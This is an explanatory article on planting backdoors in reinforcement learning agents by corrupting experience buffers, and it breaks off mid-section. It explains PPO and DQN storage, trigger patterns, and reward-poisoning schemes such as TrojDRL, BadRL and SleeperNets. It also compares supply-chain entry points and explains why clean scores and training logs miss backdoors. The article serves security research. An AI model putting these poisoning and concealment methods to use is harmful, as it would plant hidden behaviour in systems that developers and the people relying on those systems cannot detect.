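# Corrupting the rollout buffer: backdoor attacks through stored experience in reinforcement learning

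## What does an experience buffer do, and what is a backdoor?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment (such as a video game, a driving simulator or a warehouse floor) and receives a numerical reward for what it does. A neural network called the policy chooses an action based on each observation, and training adjusts the network's weights so that its choices earn more reward. Common training programs record each step in an experience buffer and compute every update from this stored data rather than from live experience.

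The policy learns from the stored records, even where they differ from what happened. An attacker who can alter the records can therefore try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the trained policy shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations. The attacker can alter the records in two ways. With malicious buffer code, the attacker replaces or modifies the buffer program so that it alters the data passing through it. With tampered records, the attacker leaves the program unchanged and changes the stored data directly.

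Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no such set to corrupt in advance. As the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out, the environment produces the data during training. The data also depends on how well the agent is playing at that moment. The buffer stores this data as it arrives.

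### The notation

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At step $t$ the agent observes $s_t$, draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(a \mid s_t)$, receives the reward $r_t$ and moves on to $s_{t+1}$. (An Atari agent sees the screen and not the console's memory, so strictly it has an observation and not the state. Papers on backdoors mostly write $s$ for both.)

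The agent's goal is a high discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Two averages build on this. The value $V(s)$ is the return the policy can expect from state $s$ onward. The action value $Q(s, a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$. Their difference is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

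$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

### One transition through PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from experience the current policy has just gathered. PPO stores this experience in a rollout buffer. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, part of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of training programs, shows the route a single step takes.

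The environment supplies an observation, and the policy network returns an action, an estimate of the state's value, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. The program passes the action to the environment, which returns a reward and the next observation. The program then writes one record, called a transition, into the rollout buffer. Each transition contains the observation, action, reward, value estimate, log-probability, and a flag that marks the start of an episode. The program repeats these steps until the buffer is full.

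Even untampered code sometimes stores a record that differs from what happened, so a mismatch isn't proof of tampering. When an episode stops only because it ran out of time, Stable-Baselines3 adds a discounted value estimate to the reward before storing it. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it can clip the action to the allowed range before sending it to the environment, but store the unclipped action.

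Once the buffer is full, the program turns rewards into advantages. In Stable-Baselines3 this calculation belongs to the buffer's own code. PPO usually starts from a one-step surprise, $\delta_t$, and adds up the surprises that follow:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The hat marks an estimate, and $\lambda$, typically 0.95, sets how quickly the weight on later $\delta$ terms shrinks. Suppose the network values a state at 2.0, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the network values the next state at 1.9. Then $\delta_t = 1 + 0.99 \times 1.9 - 2.0 = 0.88$, so the step went better than the network predicted.

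The learner now draws minibatches, small random subsets of the buffer, and changes the weights so as to raise this objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\,\theta)}{p_t}$$

$\theta$ is the current weights, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the minibatch. $p_t$ is the stored probability of the action from when the agent took it, which the learner recovers from the log-probability in the buffer. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ is the current policy's probability of that action divided by $p_t$. (Schulman and colleagues write it as $r_t(\theta)$, which is easy to confuse with the reward.) The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ around 0.1 or 0.2.

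A positive advantage makes the stored action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. Clipping limits how much one buffer can change the policy. If the agent took an action with probability 0.25 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a positive advantage gives no further incentive to raise the probability once it reaches 0.30, and a negative one gives none to lower it past 0.20. Before the first update from a fresh buffer, the current policy is the one that gathered the data, so every ratio should equal 1, which auditors can check. The full training objective also includes an error term for the value estimates, whose targets come from the same stored rewards, and a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

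The formula is still in use. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same objective and ratio as the standard method and proposes an alternative to it.

For Atari games, Schulman and colleagues ran 8 copies of the game for 128 steps each, filling a buffer of 1,024 transitions. With minibatches of 256 and three passes over the data, each buffer yields 12 weight updates before the program discards it. A run of 10 million steps fills about 9,800 buffers and makes roughly 117,000 updates.

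### One transition through DQN

The other common design keeps its experience for much longer. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the deep Q-network, or DQN, which trains a network to estimate $Q(s, a)$. It has no separate policy network, and the agent prefers the action with the highest estimate. The method is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that an older version of the agent took.

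The emulator supplies a screen image. The program converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it. The agent acts at random with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames; otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The program then stores $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in the replay buffer. This record includes the next observation, which the learner uses, but no value estimate or log-probability, because the learner recomputes values from the current network.

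After each step the learner draws 32 transitions at random from the whole buffer, which in these experiments held the most recent million frames. For each sampled transition $j$ it computes a target:

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{j+1}, a'; \theta)$$

The target $y_j$ is the stored reward $r_j$ plus the discounted value of the best next action $a'$, as estimated by the network with its current weights $\theta$. If the episode ended at that step, the target is $r_j$. The learner then reduces the squared error $(y_j - Q(s_j, a_j; \theta))^2$. For example, if the stored reward is 0, the best next action has an estimated value of 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 4.95, and a current estimate of 4 moves up towards it.

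The learner samples transitions uniformly, regardless of their importance. New records overwrite the oldest ones, but the learner revisits each transition eight times on average before then, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015).

### What makes a policy backdoored

A successful backdoor makes the policy take the attacker's chosen action, called the target action, whenever the trigger is present, and perform as well as a cleanly trained policy the rest of the time. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on a physical robot in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. The robot crossed an intersection safely while avoiding another robot, until the trigger appeared. It then took the target action, "accelerate", and crashed.

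Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the two aims as a pair of optimisation problems. In slightly simplified form:

$$\text{Attack success:}\quad \max\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^{+}(a^{+} \mid \tilde{s})\right] \qquad\qquad \text{Attack stealth:}\quad \min\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\left|V_{\pi^{+}}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the backdoored policy, $\pi$ is a policy from clean training, $a^{+}$ is the target action, and $\tilde{s}$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added. Both values in the second expression refer to the original task, without the trigger. Requiring an exact match is too strict for continuous actions, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* instead measures the distance between the agent's action and the target.

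An earlier definition, in *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the first demonstration of such attacks on deep reinforcement learning, also requires that a cleanly trained policy play about equally well with and without the trigger. Without this condition, the trigger might just be a pattern that confuses any network.

To produce a triggered observation, the attacker mixes the original with a pattern. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, give the usual formula:

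$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \odot s + m \odot \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as the observation, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The pattern replaces the original values where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues used a 3-by-3 patch in the top left corner of the latest frame, which covers 9 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame.

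A trigger can be a pattern of sensor readings instead of a picture. In one *SleeperNets* task, a simulated car senses nearby vases with 16 lidar readings, and the trigger sets four of them to show a vase on every side. The environment contains only one vase, so this combination can't occur in normal driving.

### The three measures

The poisoning rate is the share of training transitions that the attacker alters. Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter 20,000 out of 80 million, or 0.025%, which is about one record in every four buffers of 1,024 transitions. *Angel or Demon* (2026), which runs several attacks on nine control tasks, caps the rate at 0.4%, or about four records per buffer of that size. Not all papers count altered records the same way. The budget in *SleeperNets* covers observations that carry the trigger, but the attack also changes the reward of the step before each one, so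 it can alter nearly twice as many records as the budget covers.

The attack success rate is how often the trained policy takes the target action when the trigger is present. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea record a clean episode, add the trigger to every observation, and compute the probability of the target action. Vyas and colleagues count target actions during episodes in which the trigger appears. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) counts whole trials with a real robot. The TrojDRL attack succeeded in 34.5% of those trials, although its inventors had measured 99% to 100% on Atari games. The rate also needs a baseline, because a policy with no backdoor that chose randomly among Breakout's four actions would take the target action 25% of the time.

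Clean return is the total reward the policy earns when no trigger is present. Papers usually give it as a percentage of what an unpoisoned agent earns, under names such as "benign return ratio" or "clean data accuracy". Vyas and colleagues also report how far the return falls when the trigger appears, which they call the attack effectiveness rate. This rate can differ considerably from the success rate because the target action may do little harm in some states.

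### Why a good score proves little

It's tempting to treat a high clean return as a sign of health. The Breakout results of Kiourti and colleagues show the problem. They counted how many game states an agent got through, on average, before losing a life:

| Agent | No trigger | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a target action; attacker could also set actions in training | 660 | 24 |
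| Backdoor with a target action; attacker changed only observations and rewards | 621 | 26 |
| Backdoor that causes random actions | 741 | 20 |
| Clean training | 613 | 723 |

Without the trigger, all three backdoored agents lasted slightly longer than the clean one. These differences are too small to be meaningful, given the spread of several hundred states within each row, and a tester who had only the middle column could not identify the clean agent.

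An observation counts as evidence against a backdoor only if it is less likely when a backdoor exists. A successful attack leaves clean return undamaged, since that is one of the attacker's two aims. In the simulator study, Rathbun and colleagues call such an attack "nearly undetectable at test time until the trigger is introduced". The attacker does not necessarily have to sacrifice one aim for the other. *SleeperNets* includes a proof that, under its assumptions, the poisoned task and the original one have the same best policies in all trigger-free states.

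A poor clean return is some evidence of a backdoor, because crude attacks also hurt the agent's performance when the trigger is absent. In a car-racing game, a version of TrojDRL left the agent with 26.6% of its normal return, while the SleeperNets attack left it with 97% and still succeeded every time the trigger appeared.

The training curve also misses the backdoor. In Stable-Baselines3, the average episode reward in the log comes from figures the environment reports, not from the buffer. If someone rewrites rewards inside the buffer, the log still shows the agent's real score on the ordinary task, which a competent attacker takes care to preserve.

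## Why would an attacker choose the buffer over another part of the pipeline?

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, modelled an attacker who alters a batch of experience just before the learner uses it. They did not study backdoors. Their attacker used no trigger and wanted either to lower the agent's reward or to make it follow one fixed policy everywhere. But the position they described is the one a buffer attacker occupies. Each round of training has three steps:

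1. The agent acts with its current policy $\pi_k$ and produces a batch $\mathcal{O}_k$ of states, actions and rewards.
2. The attacker may replace $\mathcal{O}_k$ with an altered batch $\check{\mathcal{O}}_k$.
3. The learner computes the next policy from the batch it receives, $\pi_{k+1} = f(\pi_k, \check{\mathcal{O}}_k)$, where $f$ is the learning algorithm, such as PPO.

The attacker in this model plans one round at a time because the next batch doesn't exist yet and will depend partly on what they do to the current one. They keep a copy of the policy, train it separately on the clean batch and the altered one, and measure how much the two results differ. Because they can poison only a limited number of rounds, they send the altered batch only when the difference is large compared with earlier rounds.

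The attacker can also estimate each state's true value, because they read the original batch before altering it. The learner has only the altered records to fit its value estimates to.

Sun and colleagues tested changes to the batch on four algorithms, including PPO, and five control tasks. Planned changes lowered the agent's reward more than random changes to the rewards did. The random changes often had little effect and in some runs helped the agent. An attacker with access to the batch therefore still has to choose the changes well.

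### What the attacker can reach from the buffer

An attacker can carry out step 2 by intercepting data on its way from the environment to the learner, or by altering it in the buffer. The buffer is attractive partly because everything the learner trains on passes through it. It also stores each step's observation, action and reward together, so the attacker can add a trigger to an observation, check which action the agent took, and raise or lower the reward accordingly. Someone who controls only a camera feed can add the trigger but can't change the reward.

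Changing the buffer also doesn't alter the environment, so the game continues from its true state. Nobody watching the agent play would see anything odd, because the attacker changes the stored experience after the play is over.

The attacker can also leave the victim's training script unchanged. According to Vyas and colleagues, developers usually take components such as buffers from public libraries and call them from their own scripts. If an attacker has replaced the buffer, a reviewer who reads only the script will not find the attack.

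Vyas and colleagues also argue that the attack can persist through retraining. A developer who distrusts a model may discard its weights and retrain from scratch, perhaps with a different network. If the new run uses the same malicious buffer, the buffer will corrupt the new model too. The buffer is not part of the delivered model, so someone who inspects that model will find altered weights but not the code that altered them.

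An attacker can alter some fields with less risk of detection than others. Observations and rewards come from the environment, so the learner may have nothing to compare them with. But the agent chose its own actions, and Sun and colleagues point out that the learner can easily notice if the stored sequence differs. They also consider changes to the end-of-episode flag easier to detect and less useful to the attacker.

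They also show that altering a stored action has the same effect as tampering with the agent's controls. Suppose a car steers left and hits the kerb, and the attacker changes the recorded action to "right". The learner then associates steering right with hitting the kerb. It would have received the same record if the agent had chosen "right" and sabotaged steering had turned the wheels left.

### Altering data during the episode or after it

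The timing of the attack determines how much the attacker knows. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues distinguish inner-loop attacks, which alter experience while the agent is acting, from outer-loop attacks, which alter a finished episode before the learner uses it.

An inner-loop attacker reads the state $s_t$ before the agent does and must decide immediately whether to add the trigger. If they add it, the agent chooses its action after observing the state with the trigger. The attacker then replaces the reward, typically with $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other, where $c$ is a constant. In some versions the attacker can also override the action.

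An outer-loop attacker reads the whole episode after it ends, then decides which steps to alter and by how much. They can calculate the return $G_t$ that the agent earned from any step onward and use it to set a large enough reward. An inner-loop attacker who offers a fixed bonus of 1 for the target action can't tell whether the agent stands to earn 50 by doing something else, in which case the bonus would be too small.

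Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks in a simulated motorway-merging task, using reward constants of the same size. Their outer-loop attack had a success rate above 95% with triggers in 0.25% of observations. The better of two inner-loop attacks needed ten times as many triggers to exceed 90%, and the agent's ordinary return fell by 11%.

A rollout buffer doesn't always give the attacker a complete episode, though. In PPO's Atari setup, each copy of the game adds 128 steps per buffer, while the clean Breakout agent in the TrojDRL study had lives that averaged nearly five times that length. An attacker who alters each buffer as it fills must estimate the rest of the episode. In Stable-Baselines3, they could use the value estimates stored beside the rewards, which PPO uses for the same purpose.

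Researchers disagree about how much access an outer-loop attack requires. *SleeperNets* treats outer-loop and inner-loop attacks as requiring equal access, because it assumes that the attacker has already broken into the training machine. In their later simulator study, Rathbun and colleagues write that outer-loop attacks often require "malware with RAM level access" on the victim's machine. They argue that an inner-loop attacker can work from outside the machine by publishing a simulator that the victim downloads.

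### What other entry points offer

Rathbun and colleagues call their simulator attack Daze. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the victim's own code computes the reward. A malicious developer of such a simulator can neither read nor change the rewards, so the attack punishes the agent through the states the simulator returns.

Occasionally the simulator adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the agent continues as if nothing had happened. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. The length of this "dazed" period depends on the agent's error:

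$$\text{random steps} = \lceil k \cdot \mathcal{L}(a_t, a^{+}) \rceil$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the agent's action $a_t$ was from the target action $a^{+}$, and $k$ sets the severity. With $k = 8$, an action at distance 0.5 costs the agent four random steps. In almost any task, random behaviour earns less than a sensible policy:

$$\max_{a} Q(s, a) \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{uniform}}\left[Q(s, a')\right]$$

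The two sides are equal only when all actions are equally good. The agent learns to avoid the random steps by taking the target action whenever it sees the trigger. It loses no reward by doing this in training, but a real robot would carry out the action.

On three simulated control tasks, with triggers in 1% of steps, Daze succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, and the agents' ordinary return was at worst about 6% below that of clean agents. Two attacks that alter rewards did far worse, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them from versions designed for tasks with a short list of discrete actions. The trigger in these three tasks was a flag added to the observation, which is easier to learn than a visual pattern. On four Atari games, Daze succeeded 98% to almost 100% of the time, and SleeperNets reached 100% on all four.

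These results weaken one argument for attacking the buffer. Having the reward beside the observation is useful, but an attacker can succeed without it. An attack through the simulator is less well hidden during training, however, because the agent actually moves at random for short periods. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could disguise the random movement as domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator's conditions so that a policy copes better with the real world.

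An attacker can succeed with even less access. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a developer downloads a ready-made policy for an agent to train against. In their attack, SCAB, the downloaded opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

The opponent normally plays to win. Occasionally it performs a trigger, such as standing still for four steps, and then infers the victim's next moves from changes in the game. If those moves match the sequence the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, and the victim collects real rewards from the game. Over many matches, the victim learns that responding to the trigger with this sequence earns rewards.

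The abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse* gives a peak success rate above 90% with 3% of the data corrupted, and an 80% fall in the victim's return. Those figures describe the most favourable case, the game Boxing played by a network with memory. The attack succeeded 91.3% of the time in that case, and the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on triggers. Liu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network with 3% of the data corrupted. Success exceeded 80% in four and lay between 31% and 67% in the other eight.

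The attack wasn't always well hidden. In one version of Pong, the victim's return without triggers fell from 18.9 to 15.3. The opponent also needs extra code to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, so a plain network file would not be enough.

Other attackers target the network itself. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid a backdoor in the design of an image classifier, meaning the code that defines its layers and how they connect. They added a connection from the input image directly to a late layer, with a detector on it that has no trainable weights:

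$$D = \text{avgpool}\left(e^{\beta x} - \delta\right)^{\alpha} \times \text{avgpool}\left(e^{-\beta x} - \delta\right)^{\alpha}$$

The image $x$ has pixel values from $-1$ to 1, "avgpool" averages over a small region, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are constants. The first factor is large where there are white pixels, and the second is large where there are black ones. Their product $D$ is large only where both occur close together, as in the 3-by-3 checkerboard used as the trigger. The network adds $D$ to its internal signals, and a large $D$ outweighs the other signals.

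The classifier identified 80.2% of ordinary test images correctly but only 10.0% of images with the trigger, the same as guessing among ten classes. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then discarded all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of faces. The backdoor still worked after retraining, while two backdoors that existed only in the weights disappeared.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can build architectural backdoors from common components, including activation functions and pooling layers. A 2025 survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, says their distinguishing feature is that they survive full retraining.

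Vyas and colleagues took their assumptions about the victim from Bober-Irizar and colleagues' work on architectural backdoors. In both attacks, a developer copies code without examining it closely and trains a new model with it. But the architectural backdoor could only make the classifier fail. The attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, because they didn't know what weights the victim would end up with. A buffer attacker influences those weights during training and can aim for a particular action. The architectural backdoor's malicious layers also remain in the delivered model, where an inspector can look for a direct path from input to output.

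Finally, the attacker can wait until training is over and edit the weights. Vyas and colleagues did this in a second attack, InfrectroRL, which turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch that responds to the trigger. It requires no training data and takes minutes of computing time. The attacker could then upload the altered policy to a public repository under a name similar to the original's. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a method that can add a backdoor to any finished classifier without its training data. Without the attacker's secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree.

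Editing the weights is the most direct method but can be the least durable. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues took a classifier with a hand-edited backdoor and trained it further on new data, the backdoor was gone after a single pass.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can change | Survives retraining from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (Daze) | Simulator code that the victim downloads | Observations and the effects of actions | Yes, in the same simulator |
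| Opponent (SCAB) | A policy the victim trains against | Only what a legal player can influence | Yes, against the same opponent |
| Network architecture | The code that defines the layers | The network's internal signals | Yes, with the same architecture |
| Finished weights | The model file, after training | Any weight | No |
| Buffer code | A component inside the training program | Every stored field, and potentially the loss and weights | Yes, with the same buffer |
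| Stored records | Write access to the data | Stored fields only | Only if the learner reuses the records |

In the last column, only the entries for architecture and weights are based on retraining experiments, which used image classifiers. The other entries are inferred, because the attacker's code or data is present again in the new run.

### Does a buffer attack really need less access?

Vyas and colleagues say their attacks work with "significantly reduced adversarial privileges". In their comparison, earlier attackers must get into the victim's training system, while the buffer attacker publishes a component that the victim installs. This difference matters because publishing a library is easier than breaking into a company's servers.

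However, it mostly describes how the attacker gets in, with little about what they can do afterwards. The same comparison lists the buffer attack as altering observations, actions and rewards, and SleeperNets as altering only observations and rewards, so the buffer attacker has more power by that measure.

Stable-Baselines3 is a Python library, and Python does not isolate imported modules from each other. Code in the buffer therefore runs with the same permissions as the code that calculates the loss and updates the weights. It could change the loss or the weights directly, copy files, or install other software. Vyas and colleagues cite real supply-chain attacks as evidence that their scenario is feasible, including a malicious package disguised as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. But the attacker in that example could run any code, and so had many options besides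 the buffer.

Liu and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier backdoor research as a whole, arguing that the access it assumes "would obviate the need to attack". This is too strong where the trained policy will run somewhere else. A backdoor lets an attacker who can run code on a training server this month influence the robot or vehicle that uses the policy next year, even if they have no access to it by then.

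An attacker could also plant a backdoor through the loss or the weights, but the buffer may be more convenient. Its records have much the same format whatever network the developer uses, whereas an edit to the weights has to fit that network's layers, and later updates may undo it. In Stable-Baselines3, the buffer's code already reshapes arrays and turns rewards into advantages, so a few more lines of arithmetic might not stand out. A change to the loss would sit in the code that defines the algorithm, which a developer is probably more likely to read.

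Malicious code can also look ordinary in other parts of the pipeline. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) includes a study in which 14 people compared clean and backdoored versions of the code for two image-and-text models. Before they knew about any backdoor, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After they were told that one might be present, only one participant found the mechanism, and only in one of the models. If reviewers overlook malicious code in a model definition this often, hiding it in the buffer may do little more to help an attacker avoid detection.

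A drawback of corrupting the buffer is that the attacker depends on the victim's training run to turn altered records into the intended behaviour, and may never see whether it did. An attacker who edits finished weights can test the result before releasing it.

An attacker who can only tamper with the records in a buffer, and not with its code, has less power. Some training systems keep experience in a shared or remote store that several machines can write to. Someone with write access to that store can change observations and rewards, but can't run code inside the learner or directly change the loss or the weights. They also have to change a record after a machine writes it and before the learner reads it. With a rollout buffer, that may leave very little time.

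An attacker who can only read and write records also knows less about the learner. Sun and colleagues distinguish a "monitoring" attacker, who can see the learner's algorithm and current policy, from a "tapping" attacker, who sees only the data. Malicious buffer code could give an attacker the monitoring view, while access to the records alone is closer to tapping. Sun and colleagues also ran their attack without access to the policy. The attacker trained an imitation of the policy on the same records and used it to plan changes. This reduced the agent's reward, though by less than an attack with full knowledge of the policy, and the attacker still had to know which algorithm the learner was using.

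The evidence for replay buffers is weaker. Sun and colleagues tested their method on one off-policy algorithm, where it sharply reduced the agent's reward. But the attacker in that test could alter the exact minibatch the learner had drawn, and did so at every update. Sun and colleagues say that an attacker with access to only the stored data could still alter or insert records, but they did not test this.

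## How does an altered record become a hidden behaviour?

The learner updates the policy on altered records in the same way as on any others, so the policy learns the backdoor from them. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to some observations in a PPO rollout buffer and sets the reward for those steps to +1 if the stored action is the target action and −1 otherwise. If the advantages have the same signs as these rewards, each update makes the target action more likely when the trigger is present, and other actions less likely.

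Most records in the buffer are still unaltered. They contain similar observations without the trigger, along with the true rewards. The network can fit both the altered and unaltered records only if its output depends on the trigger. After enough updates, it acts normally on ordinary observations and takes the target action when the trigger appears.

Kiourti and colleagues realised that rewarding the target action is not enough. They attacked an actor-critic method, which, like the related PPO, computes an advantage by comparing each outcome with the network's own value estimate. If every triggered record had a reward of +1, the value estimate for triggered states would rise to +1 and the advantage would shrink towards zero. Their stronger attacker therefore overrode the agent's actions, making it take the target action on half of the triggered steps, with a reward of +1, and a different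 action on the other half, with a reward of −1. Leaving later rewards aside, this keeps the expected value near 0 and the advantages near +1 and −1. A weaker attacker, who can't override actions, rewards or punishes whatever action the agent takes.

### A task with two actions

We also have to consider later rewards, because an agent that gives up a large future reward for a small immediate one has learned badly. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) illustrate this in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* with a task small enough to work through by hand.

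The agent begins in a state called Start and has two actions. The honest action leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The target action ends the episode. Neither action earns anything at the moment the agent takes it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the honest action is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 9$$

and the target action is worth 0. An attacker who wants the agent to choose the target action when it sees the trigger in Start has to close this gap of 9. In what follows, the attacker alters only the records of Start that carry the trigger, and Prosper goes on paying 1 per step.

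### Fixed rewards

The simplest approach is static reward poisoning, which stores the same $+c$ or $-c$ in every triggered state. In the example, the target action is worth $c$, and the honest action is worth $9 - c$ because the agent still goes on to Prosper after the penalty. The target action is better only if $c > 9 - c$, so $c$ must be above 4.5. With $c = 1$, the value Kiourti and colleagues used in TrojDRL, the target action would be worth 1 and the honest action 8, so the agent would ignore the trigger.

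The required size of $c$ also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the honest action is worth 99 and $c$ must exceed 49.5. As the discount factor approaches 1, the required $c$ grows without limit.

Making $c$ enormous causes a different problem, which Rathbun and colleagues demonstrate in *SleeperNets* with a second small task. The agent can take a fast or a slow route to a goal that pays $c$. The slow route passes through one extra state. If each state along the way carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, an agent that has learned the target action collects $+c$ whenever this happens. The extra state is one more chance to collect it:

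$$\text{fast: } \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

The slow route is better when $\beta$, the fraction of states that carry the trigger, exceeds $1 - \gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold is 1% of states. Above that threshold, the agent learns to take the slow route on the ordinary task, and its clean return falls.

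TrojDRL nevertheless worked on Atari games with rewards of +1 and −1. Kiourti and colleagues required their attacker to stay within the normal range of rewards, which they had scaled to between −1 and 1. The attack probably worked because one action rarely matters much in these games. The inception paper notes that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without harm. The gap in value between the best action and the target action is then small, so a small $c$ is enough to close it.

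The gap is larger in Highway Merge, the simulated motorway task, where a badly timed "merge right" can end the episode in a crash. Rathbun and colleagues ran a version of TrojDRL with $c = 40$ there, and the attack still succeeded only 57% of the time.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, kept the fixed reward but chose more carefully which records to alter. They set $c$ to the smallest positive reward in each task, and ranked states by how much harm the target action would do there:

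$$V_A(s) = Q^{*}(s, \pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}(s, a^{+})$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for the original task and $Q^{*}$ gives its action values. Cui and colleagues call $V_A$ the attack value. In the two-action task, Start has an attack value of 9. The attacker estimates the ranking in advance by training in their own simulator of the task, then adds the trigger only in states near the top.

BadRL also adjusts the trigger pattern until the weight changes from triggered observations resemble those from clean ones. Ordinary training then tends to reinforce the backdoor, which it might otherwise have erased. On four Atari games, with 0.002% to 0.003% of training data altered, BadRL succeeded 100% of the time. At the same rates, TrojDRL reached 99% on Pong but only 16% to 35% on the other three.

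Much of BadRL's success seems to come from its tuned trigger. When Rathbun and colleagues tested BadRL with an ordinary hand-made pattern, it succeeded 99.3% of the time on Breakout, 47% on the Atari game Q\*bert, and 0.2% on Highway Merge. They suggest that BadRL picks the states that are hardest to poison. The worked example supports this, because there $c$ has to exceed half the attack value. BadRL chooses states where the target action is most harmful, and in those states a small fixed reward is least likely to make that action look good.

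Cui and colleagues prove that a suitable backdoored policy exists, provided that triggered observations never occur naturally and that each targeted state has a single best action. But their theorem does not guarantee that training with a reward as small as BadRL's will produce that policy.

### Cancelling what comes next

SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on what follows. This is called dynamic reward poisoning. In a triggered state, the attacker stores

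$$r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The second term removes everything the agent stands to earn later.

In the two-action task, Prosper is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The attacker stores a reward of $0 - 0.9 \times 10 = -9$ for the honest action. The agent then earns a discounted 9 from Prosper, so the total is 0. Nothing follows the target action, so the attacker stores a reward of 1 and the total is 1. The target action is worth 1 more than the honest action, and this difference would be the same at any discount factor. At 0.99, the stored reward for the honest action would be −99.

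The attacker also has to protect the state before the trigger. Suppose one step leads to Start. Without the trigger, Start is worth 9. With the trigger, it is worth only 1 to an agent that has learned the target action. If the attacker did nothing about this, the previous state would seem worse than it is, and the agent might learn to avoid it. SleeperNets therefore adds the discounted difference to the previous step's reward:

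$$r_{\text{previous}} + \gamma V(s) - \gamma V(\tilde{s})$$

In the example, the addition is $0.9 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 7.2$. With this addition, the agent values the previous state the same as it would have without the attack.

### What the SleeperNets theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two results about the altered task. The first is that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. Because the future value cancels out, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy chooses the target action, which is at most 1.

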